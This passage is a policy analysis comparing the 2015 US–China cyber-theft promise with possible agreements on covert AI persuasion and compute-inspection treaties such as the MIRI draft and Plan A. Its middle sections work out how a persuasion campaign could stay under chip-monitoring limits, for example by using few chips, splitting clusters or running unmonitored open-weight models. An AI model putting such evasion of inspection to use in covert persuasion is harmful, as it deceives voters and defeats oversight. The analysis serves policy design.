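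Obama said that the US government did not engage in commercial cyber espionage, so by his account it gave up nothing in the agreement. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) traces the distinction between commercial and other espionage to American practice in the Cold War, when US spies mostly studied Soviet technology to understand what it could do. They had little reason to copy it, since it was usually inferior.

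The words "knowingly support" let either government deny involvement in a theft and blame an independent hacker, much as Moscow had disowned the Comintern. In the White House's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recalled Xi saying that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people, and said he accepted this. But the two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from their territory, so Washington could still ask Beijing to investigate a thief even if Beijing denied any part in the theft.

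### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

Pressure on China had been building for more than two years. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant attributed years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation unfounded. A few months later Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance made it much harder for the United States to complain.

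In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials over commercial hacking. The officers were in China, so they were unlikely to stand trial, and many Americans doubted the charges would achieve anything. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

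On 16 September, just over a week before Xi arrived in Washington, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions in the week of the visit would have ruined it, and Xi presumably agreed to the promise partly to avoid them. Obama kept the threat of sanctions after Xi agreed, whereas Roosevelt had kept no such leverage over Moscow. Standing beside Xi, Obama said that the United States could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking, and that the question was whether actions would follow words.

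### The ministerial dialogue and hotline

The two governments also set up a dialogue on cybercrime, with a first meeting due by the end of 2015 and two a year after that. A Chinese official of ministerial rank would lead one side, and the US Secretary of Homeland Security and Attorney General the other. The dialogue's task was to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help. If officials could not settle a request, they could use a hotline to pass it to their superiors. The AI incident channel agreed in 2026 has no published task this specific.

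China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, was to take part in the meetings where Americans would complain about breaches. The ministry was one of the agencies most likely to break the promise. Three years later, the United States accused hackers of stealing commercial secrets in association with the ministry, so its attendance did not guarantee restraint.

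In 2017 the Trump administration and China moved the cyber dialogue into a new Law Enforcement and Cyber Security Dialogue, according to ChinaFile's *Cyber Norms in U.S.-China Relations* (2017). Hacking was back at the presidential level by September 2026, when Washington reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Xi, according to Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026).

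### Counting intrusions

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, using data from early 2013 to mid-2016. It found 262 "compromises", or cases in which a group entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries or territories.

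The number of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, stated that breaches had dropped by 90 per cent in two years and concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), a FireEye analyst contrasted this with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups that researchers had tracked in 2013. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

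FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw through its customers, products and investigations. But American intelligence officials quietly agreed that attacks had declined, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

The remaining break-ins were harder to classify than to count. After August 2015, one group broke into an American technology company's network and began collecting files on navigational software, which has both military and commercial uses. FireEye wrote that it could not reliably tell commercial theft from military espionage without knowing who eventually used the data. The promise depended on intent, so even a well-documented intrusion might not prove that a government had broken it.

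### The findings of 2018

By June 2018 the security company CrowdStrike was reporting that Chinese hacking of American companies was accelerating after a lull of several years. The targets included firms in biomedicine, robotics and AI (Johnson 2018, *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies*). The US Trade Representative had already accused China of violating the promise, in a report that helped to justify new tariffs. Yet in July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence and might seek further dialogue (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

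That month William Evanina, the chief US counterintelligence official, said that the promise had produced a "lull" but had not stopped the theft, Defense One (2018) reported. The Diplomat drew a more favorable conclusion from a report by Evanina's office, which implied that the promise might have reduced the kind of espionage it targeted. Both accounts can be true if commercial theft fell and then partly rose again.

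In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems. They allegedly used these companies to reach clients in at least a dozen countries, in industries from banking to mining. In the department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the alleged hacking violated China's promise. No court has tried the two men.

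Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, also accused China of breaking matching promises it made in 2015 to Britain and to the G20 group of large economies, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

### Rival explanations for the fall

The promise cannot have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned readers not to take FireEye's numbers as proof that the deal was working (Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*). The promise might still have kept the numbers low. Testing this would require knowing whether commercial theft fell further than spying on governments after September 2015, but FireEye's total combines the two.

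The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing much better, since the decline began within weeks of them. Embarrassment may have mattered as well as fear of punishment. In early 2016 Hao Yeli, a retired Chinese general who had helped lead one of the army's cyber departments, wrote of the need to counter the presumption that China's cyber forces mainly stole intellectual property.

Xi's internal reforms plausibly contributed to the decline. His anti-corruption campaign, which was under way by January 2013, discouraged officers from using state equipment for private gain, which probably included some commercial hacking. The reorganisation that brought the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force came only at the end of 2015, so it could have prolonged the decline but not started it.

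If Chinese hackers had switched to quieter methods, theft would have appeared to fall further than it really had. FireEye saw one group replace its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. But another group used the same tools against chemical companies for two years, and a third stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. If Beijing had ordered all its hackers to hide better, FireEye would probably have seen a more uniform change.

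There is stronger evidence that much of the espionage moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. An article in The Strategist described this shift, with the army turning to military tasks and the ministry exploiting ambiguities in the promise. Another, *Hacking for ca$h*, judged that the promise had modified China's behaviour without ending it. The methods in the December 2018 case also show why counting break-ins can mislead. A hacker who enters one computer-services company may reach dozens of its clients, so the number of intrusions can fall while the amount stolen rises.

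Most likely, exposure, indictments and Xi's campaign for discipline began the decline, and the promise helped sustain it for a year or two. The promise also improved relations during that time. Segal wrote in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the dispute had become much less heated a year after the summit.

### Cyber theft and AI persuasion compared

| Question | Commercial cyber theft | Covert AI persuasion |
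|---|---|---|
| Can the victim detect it? | Often, though sometimes years later | Rarely |
| Can private firms count it? | Yes, as break-ins to networks | They can count accounts and views, but not changed opinions |
| Do both governments call the purpose illegitimate? | Yes, in public | Only in general terms |
| Who could Washington punish? | Companies that profit and trade abroad | Officials and contractors, who may have little to lose |

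A hacker who steals from a company has to enter its computers and usually leaves traces there, such as unfamiliar software or a bundle of files ready for removal, which the company can hire investigators to examine. A voter who argues about tariffs with an account posing as an Ohio farmer has no such evidence and no reason to look for any. The useful records belong to the social media platform and, in some cases, to an AI provider.

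Companies pay private firms to find intruders, which gives those firms a reason to count break-ins. Nobody pays in the same way to find out whether someone posing online as a farmer has misled them. Graphika and OpenAI publish counts of accounts and posts, but these are poor measures of persuasion. A police unit can run thousands of accounts that nobody reads, while a skilled operator might hold long conversations with 500 people in one congressional district. If an agreement judged compliance by the number of fake accounts, a shift from the first kind of operation to the second would count as progress, even though it might persuade more people.

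In 2015 both presidents publicly condemned commercial cyber theft. Xi said that China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets", so the United States could later accuse China of breaking a standard that Xi had endorsed. Both governments also condemn foreign interference, but they disagree about what counts as interference, and both have used fake accounts abroad. A promise on persuasion would probably require Washington to give up something it does, which would make the promise harder to obtain. It would also offer Beijing a direct benefit that the 2015 promise did not.

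Penalties are also a much stronger threat against commercial theft than against political influence operations. A company that receives stolen designs wants to sell its products, often to Americans, so sanctions threaten the people who gain from the theft, but a provincial police unit has no foreign sales to lose. In April 2023 the Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over fake accounts that harassed dissidents and spread propaganda, yet Spamouflage was active in the elections of 2024 and 2026. A 2018 executive order authorises sanctions for election interference, but Washington would struggle to justify severe ones over posts that almost nobody had read. Contractors with foreign customers or investors would be easier to deter.

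### Features that carry over

Negotiators could reuse the basic bargain of 2015, in which each government keeps a capability and gives up one use of it. They could also copy the matching texts, the duty to answer requests for help and the presence of the security ministries. A rule against false identities would improve on the 2015 wording because investigators would not have to prove an operator's motive. Chinese officials who posed online as an American motorist and praised Chinese electric cars would break the rule whether they wanted to sell cars or weaken support for tariffs.

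Other countries could join an agreement on AI persuasion, as Britain and the G20 did with the 2015 promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Old Threat* recommended a coalition against renewed Chinese theft. A similar coalition on persuasion might include Japan and the Philippines, which have each been targeted by covert campaigns from the United States or China.

The 2015 promise depended heavily on victims detecting theft and on sanctions against the companies that profit from it. Neither carries over to AI persuasion, so platforms and AI companies would have to detect violations, and each government would need to decide on penalties before signing.

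The two governments would also need a count that began well before the agreement. People could see that the decline had started before the 2015 promise only because FireEye's data went back more than two years earlier. If the company had begun counting in September 2015, the promise alone would have seemed to explain the low numbers that followed. Researchers could start a comparable record of covert influence operations now by checking the same platforms with the same search methods each month.

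## Proposed compute treaties and what their inspectors could see

The 2015 promise on cyber theft did not provide for inspectors. Two groups of AI researchers have since published detailed proposals for a US–China agreement that would place inspectors in both countries' data centres and chip factories. Both groups want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, from arriving before anyone knows how to control it, and neither is mainly concerned with persuasion. But the agreement would create inspection rights that a later one on persuasion might use, if inspectors could detect persuasion at all.

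Both proposals depend on companies needing thousands of specialised chips to train the most advanced models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, recommends inspecting compute for this reason, and because large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Engineers measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and often compare chips with the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

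### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that much. Models that existed before the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

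Developers would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and show inspectors the code and data. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. Smaller runs would need no approval.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each government would update a register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Companies could keep their chips and continue serving customers with existing models, while inspectors checked that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training.

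An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Either country could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory, so each would also gather its own intelligence. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the hardware of anyone building superintelligence. These terms go far beyond anything the two governments have discussed, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for them does not exist.

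### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes the proposed deal. The US and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. AI companies would continue to train models there, under a limit on capability that both governments would raise at the same pace. Engineers would need another one to two years to finish the monitoring equipment.

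Data centres that train the most advanced models would have to publish their methods, while those that serve customers would "remain private", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. If the deal broke down, each side could, as a penalty, use kill switches to destroy the computing power the other had added since signing.

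Sources disagree about how private the customer data centres would be. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments would locate almost all inference (running trained models to produce answers) and could read it as plain text by tapping optical cables. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run with a company guarantee to consumers that no record of their conversations was kept, while up to 100 billion could run without one. The two descriptions are compatible if "private" means hidden from the public and the rival country, but not from a company's own government.

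One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that the plan would still work if far more inference went unrecorded, and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models. Both concessions would matter a great deal for an agreement on persuasion, because persuasion takes place during inference and an open-weight model lets an operator do it without any company's help.

### Persuasion and politics in the two proposals

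None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft deals with persuasion or political use. Scher and colleagues mention propaganda among the dangers of more capable AI, but their remedy is to stop AI from becoming more capable. An appendix sketches how the two governments could approach the full treaty in stages. In the first stage, the leaders would promise to avoid AI for "certain prohibited purposes" and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including election systems. The promise on election systems would cover attacks on voter rolls and counting machines, but not attempts to influence voters' opinions. The draft does not list the prohibited purposes, so the governments could include covert persuasion.

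In its account of the deal, *Introducing Plan A* describes no limit on persuasion or political use. The plan relies on AI to improve politics. In a supplement, the team imagines AI forecasters that advise voters, politicians and journalists, and the blog post expresses the hope that these forecasters could "assert convincingly" that the policies they recommend would work. A cap on persuasion capability might interfere with this, but a ban on covert persuasion would not if the forecasters worked openly.

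The MIRI draft would limit persuasion capability indirectly, since nobody could train larger models. But the models that beat champion debaters in 2026 would stay in service if the treaty began now. Post-training for persuasion would also use too little compute to require reporting. A consultant could train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters once on 56,283 conversations, the number that researchers collected in the British experiments. At 5,000 tokens per conversation (a token is about three quarters of a word), this would take roughly 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 1 per cent of the amount at which inspectors would start to monitor training, and a single H100 could do it in less than four days. Writing better instructions for the model would not count as training.

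### Ten million conversations on seven chips

Running a persuasion campaign also takes few chips. As an illustration, suppose an agency wants to hold ten million conversations in a month, each 5,000 tokens long, with the same 70-billion-parameter model. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.4×10¹¹ FLOP per token. The campaign's 5×10¹⁰ tokens would therefore take about 7×10²¹ FLOP.

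An H100 that sustains 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, performs roughly 10²¹ operations in 30 days. The agency would therefore need about seven chips. Chips that serve live conversations often work much less efficiently, because messages arrive unevenly and the chips wait for data. If they ran at a quarter of that speed, the agency would need 27.

| Conversations in a month | Compute (FLOP) | H100s at the higher speed | H100s at a quarter of that speed | More than 16 H100s? |
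|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7×10²⁰ | 1 | 3 | No |
| 10 million | 7×10²¹ | 7 | 27 | Only at the lower speed |
| 100 million | 7×10²² | 68 | 270 | Yes |

A campaign of ten million conversations would be enormous by current standards. About 10,000 voters replied to the Wisconsin chatbot. If each had held a conversation of this length, one H100 could have handled them all in five to twenty hours.

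At the higher speed, the ten-million campaign would fall below the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to drop to eight, but the campaign would fall below that too. At the lower speed, the campaign would need 27 chips for one month, so the treaty would cover it. But the agency could stay under the limit by running 14 chips for two months or by putting 14 chips in each of two buildings. The draft forbids governments to split up clusters to escape the rule, but inspectors would have to find both buildings to prove that a government had done so.

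A group of 27 H100s would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Each H100 uses 700 watts, so 27 would use less than 20 kilowatts, not counting cooling, and neither satellite images nor electricity records would show anything unusual.

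Chip tracking could meet both proposals' standards and still miss thousands of such campaigns. Plan A, as quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it began a year before the deal. The likely range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. Even at the lower speed, that many chips could run about 55,000 campaigns of ten million conversations at once.

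A chip count that missed 1 per cent of the world's supply might be tolerable in a treaty on superintelligence. In their summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But an influence operation does not have to keep up, because it needs only a model good enough to persuade and a few unmonitored chips. Such a count would therefore place no practical limit on it.

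### Inspections and workload checks

Inspectors inside a declared data centre could compare serial numbers with the register, check seals and cameras, and measure power and heat. These checks would reveal hidden or missing chips, but not whether the chips were being used for persuasion, because a server writing posts for fake Texan accounts would look the same to inspectors as one helping with homework.

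Workload classification would give inspectors a little more information. Chips training a large model constantly exchange huge amounts of data, far more than chips answering customers (inference). Inspectors could therefore identify training from network traffic, or require cables slow enough to make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. But they still could not see the content of a model's answers. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to check whether anyone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They are unsure how hard it would be to monitor inference.

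Inspectors would need some access to the conversations to find persuasion. Engineers have proposed ways to provide this without handing over every customer's messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a system in which devices on the cables compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data were. An auditor could later name a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a separate facility designed to check them without exposing them.

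A related proposal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, adds random sampling and reruns some of the computations to check that the operator has reported them honestly. The system is meant to verify that a data centre runs only approved models and does not use them for anything on a banned list.

If the two governments put covert political persuasion on that list, software in the checking facility could classify a sample of conversations and report only the number of suspicious ones. If one conversation in 10,000 belonged to a covert operation, a random sample of 30,000 would include three on average and have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the software wrongly flagged one innocent conversation in 1,000, it would also produce about 30 false alarms. Someone would then have to read the flagged conversations, most of which would be between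 innocent people and a chatbot.

Reading single conversations might not be enough, since a request rarely reveals its purpose. Auditing customers would work better. A provider could look for accounts that produced political messages in bulk, then check who was paying for them and whether the messages named the sponsor. The foreign auditor could then confirm that the provider had run the agreed search on all its records. This would catch an operator who used ChatGPT or Alibaba's service, but not one who ran a model on seven chips in an office.

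Governments would also have to limit what auditors learn, because the records would show what citizens think about politics and which arguments change their minds. The British researchers used this kind of data to train the model that made a small chatbot more persuasive, so a careless audit could help the inspecting country's influence operations.

Hardware could give the records some protection. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* discusses trusted execution environments, which are secure parts of a chip that record what software runs and restrict what it can do. An auditor could use one to confirm, without seeing the records, that the agreed software had searched them. But new security features take years to reach chips, and each government would have good reason to distrust a chip from the other country.

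### Training records and tests of released models

Plan A's rule that developers publish their training methods would reveal much more about persuasion than a chip count. Outside experts could check the published methods for signs that a company had rewarded a model for changing people's opinions, or trained it to favour one side on Taiwan. 80,000 Hours lists exposing "hidden biases" among the benefits. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in favour of this part of the plan, argues more broadly that the world could learn which methods are frightening and stop using them.

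In the case of persuasion, publication could also backfire. A campaign consultant who read that a post-training method added five points to a model's persuasive effect could copy it on a small open-weight model. Labs might still be reluctant to use such methods if their customers and competitors would find out. But the consultant would not need the kind of data centre the rule covers, which trains the most advanced models.

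Inspectors could also test finished models. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical staff may examine models whose training they have approved, mainly to learn whether the FLOP limits are low enough. They could run a before-and-after persuasion experiment during these examinations, though the result would not apply to a model that a customer later retrained.

A technique called provable inference could let inspectors check whether a company was using the model they had tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that it attaches a kind of signature to a model's output, so that others can trace the output to a specific set of parameters. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. If a candidate's chatbot signed its messages, an auditor could confirm that the campaign had not swapped in a more persuasive version. The technique could help enforce a rule on open political use,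 but it would not help find covert operations, because an operator posing as an Ohio farmer would leave the signature off.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Influence operations need managers, translators and technicians, sometimes hundreds of them, and these people are likely to know more about the operations than any machine's records would show. The MIRI draft would give informants anonymous ways to report, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families.

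As written, these protections apply only to people who report violations of the agreement or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. A Chinese police officer who revealed a network of fake voters would not qualify. The governments could extend the protections by making covert persuasion a violation, but each would then be encouraging its own operators to defect. Beijing would object to an American visa for that officer as strongly as Washington would object to a military contractor taking its files to China.

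Spies can also uncover orders and payments that no data-centre inspection would show. The draft bars members from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and creates an office that receives intelligence in confidence. A government could give the office evidence it did not want to publish, but the office would have to pass everything it received to both the United States and China. If the United States submitted an intercepted message from a Chinese ministry, China could work out how the Americans had obtained it. The rule would assure each country that the office hides nothing about chips, but it would discourage both from using the office to report covert operations.

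### The dispute over verifiability

Shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi in 2026, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, advised the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that nobody can verify an AI agreement, because a research programme that complies looks the same as one that does not, and a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities. The paper says AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the measure used to limit battleships in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. It concludes that a country that kept to an agreement would fall behind one that cheated.

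The institute supports this with two cases. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built the ships it wanted, while the other members had designed their fleets around the treaty limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

The naval case is weak evidence that agreements cannot be verified, since Japan left openly. It does show that a country can gain an advantage by leaving, which is why the MIRI draft requires a departing member to give up its chips and Plan A has kill switches. The biological case is stronger evidence, but that convention has no inspectors, so it shows what can happen when governments sign without a means of checking, not that inspections would have failed. Scher and colleagues point to START I, the 1991 American–Soviet nuclear weapons treaty, under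 which the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an earlier report led from Oxford, concludes that many possible AI agreements look verifiable, and that rules for large data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. In presenting the case for Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one.

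On this view, FLOP and chips are the equivalent of tonnage in naval treaties. The comparison works reasonably well for the largest training runs, but it gets worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, developers could match a model trained at today's limit with about a twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

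R Street does not discuss persuasion, but its objection is much stronger there. A 70-billion-parameter model that runs on a few chips can serve both a hospital and a propaganda office, much as a laboratory can produce either vaccines or weapons. No measure of compute can distinguish these uses. The replies to R Street rely on large data centres being hard to hide, but running a persuasion campaign does not require one.

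Even good verification would leave some disputes open. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead or who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

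## How later agreements could follow a first one

Chip counts would reveal little about persuasion, so a later agreement on it would have to build on other parts of the first one, such as a working communication channel or a shared technical standard. Under Dong's June 2026 proposal, which needs only these, the two governments would take time to consult before reacting to a suspected fake, make provenance labels readable in both countries, and put more authoritative records online.

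### Dong's three steps

Dong wants the governments to have a few hours to consult during a major incident before either responds politically. Dong notes that someone can make a realistic video in minutes, but forensic specialists take days or weeks to verify one. Officials would therefore have to rely on faster evidence. In the earlier example of a fake naval collision, both sides would know where their ships had been and could exchange positions at once. A leaked recording of a Chinese general planning an attack on Taiwan would be much harder to settle, because Beijing would deny it whether or not it was real.

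Each capital would need an official authorized to answer at any hour. Existing arrangements are far slower. One US–China pact on military communications gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023), and by then a fake would have done its damage.

Making labels readable is mainly an engineering problem. China has a mandatory national standard for labels, its first on AI, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. A guide described by Digital Policy Alert specifies how to write the hidden label into common image files. The label is written in XMP, a widely used format for storing information inside a file, with named fields for the company that produced the content and the platform that distributed it. Meta, Apple and Google use a different marker for AI-made images, maintained by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. C2PA, an industry specification,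 also uses this marker and adds a digital signature that shows whether the file has changed since a company signed it.

Engineers could easily write software that reads both kinds of label. American platforms would also need a list of the codes that identify Chinese companies. Dong also proposes that each country should be able to tell whether someone has altered the content. Signatures can show this, unlike plain text fields, which a forger can copy. But if a Chinese platform added its name to a file after an American company had signed it, the signature would probably no longer match. Engineers would have to agree on which parts of a file a platform may change. The governments would have to decide whose signatures to trust, which is harder because each would be relying on companies that the other can pressure.

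The third step needs no agreement. Each country would publish official records and primary documents in machine-readable form, so that chatbots can cite reliable sources on disputes between the two. For example, a joint archive could hold both governments' lists of results from the September summit, and a chatbot could then explain where the texts differ. This would help fill the data voids that let the false Talarico story spread. But a propaganda office would also call its output authoritative, and a competition to publish the most material about Taiwan would itself be an attempt to persuade by influencing what chatbots say.

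### Rival views of what the talks are for

Dong would add disinformation to the agenda, while most American proposals would keep it short. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington, want technical experts to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. Their initial list covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and dangerous errors by AI systems, but not persuasion. They do not want the two sides to trade concessions. Limits might come later, after "a gradual process of confidence-building".

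Later agreements could take the form of "parallel" action, an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt a safeguard because it saw the benefit for itself, and the two might then announce their policies together. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons can be read this way, since the negotiators settled only the timing and setting of the announcement. To limit covert persuasion, each president could announce a policy of not running fake accounts in the other country, without having to accept inspectors or admit to past operations.

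At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He cited a lack of data and the two countries' different views of the risks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The lack of data is a weaker objection for persuasion than for many AI risks, because researchers have already measured AI persuasion in experiments on more than 100,000 people. There is much less data on how governments use it.

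McGuire, a former White House official, takes a harder line in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit. McGuire argues that China wants a dialogue mainly to gain access to American technology, and would limit talks to safety while tightening export controls to widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then have more reason to accept limits, because it would fear American models and expect Washington to detect cheating. Even if this strategy worked for the most advanced models, it would give Washington little leverage over persuasion. The experiment with a small Llama model suggests that a Chinese agency two years behind could still run an effective persuader.

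Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, is more ambitious. It urges the two governments to start discussing how to slow development of the most advanced AI, and argues that this requires self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party, for instance, might fear that an out-of-control American model would cause chaos in China and threaten its rule. The report proposes five results, including an "AI red phone" and a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would start narrow and could expand later. The summit produced a channel and a date for the next exchange but no definition, so nobody yet knows whether an influence operation could count as such a threat.

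The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that many observers took as stating Beijing's conditions. CCTV asked Washington to distinguish such threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules bind its own companies first. Given American speech law, Washington could meet the second condition much more easily with a promise about covert operations than with a cap on persuasion capability.

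Chinese scholars mostly favour starting with less sensitive subjects, though some count disinformation among the serious ones. Their views appear in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019. In it, Xiao Qian lists large-scale disinformation, along with cyber operations and biological research, as a source of cross-border instability. Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that AI-made audio, video and news could disrupt a rival's public opinion and decision-making, and so undermine strategic stability. Sun Chenghao would limit military matters to agreed principles for now and begin practical cooperation on other subjects.

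These scholars are not negotiators, but they describe false content as a danger to crisis management, and a Chinese official could do the same without conceding anything about propaganda. If an American official raised "election interference," Chinese officials would deny it, but they might agree to meet about "fabricated content during a military incident."

### A promise not to stir up dissent in China

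In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Washington should reassure Beijing before asking for restraint. If the United States used AI to gain political influence abroad, for example by stirring up dissent in China, the Chinese Communist Party would be more likely to see American AI as a threat to its survival. It might then cut corners on safety, merge China's AI companies into a national champion or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. If the party felt secure, it would have more room to take precautions.

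McGuire expects fear to have nearly the opposite effect, and thinks Beijing will negotiate once it sees American AI as a profound risk to its security. There is little direct evidence for either view, because no Chinese government has yet faced a decisive American lead in AI. The two policies could also be combined. Washington could keep its restrictions on chips, which affect how strong China becomes, and still promise not to use AI covertly against the Communist Party's rule in China, since that promise would not require sharing any technology.

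After the reported CIA campaign, Beijing would have good reason to doubt a US assurance alone, although its control of Chinese platforms would help it check compliance. A ban on false identities would avoid the old dispute over open criticism, which a promise not to encourage dissent would revive.

This argument also implies that a limit on political use might help produce the first agreement, whereas most proposals assume the limit would come later.

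### Nuclear testing, 1963 to 1996

The history of nuclear test bans shows how one agreement can lead to another, and how long the later ones can take. American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a complete ban in 1958 but could not agree on underground tests, which from a distance are hard to tell apart from small earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

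The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the politics of American–Soviet nuclear talks, which McGuire writes had achieved nothing substantive until then. In June 1963 the two countries set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect tests from outside the other's territory. A persuasion agreement might likewise cover only what is easy to detect, including public posts but leaving out private conversations.

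The hotline and the test ban both came out of the Cuban Missile Crisis, so one did not lead directly to the other. But the hotline did make a later agreement easier. When Washington and Moscow promised in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, they could use the existing line for urgent messages. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposes a similar agreement for AI. The two governments could later add fabricated content to the list of incidents without building anything new.

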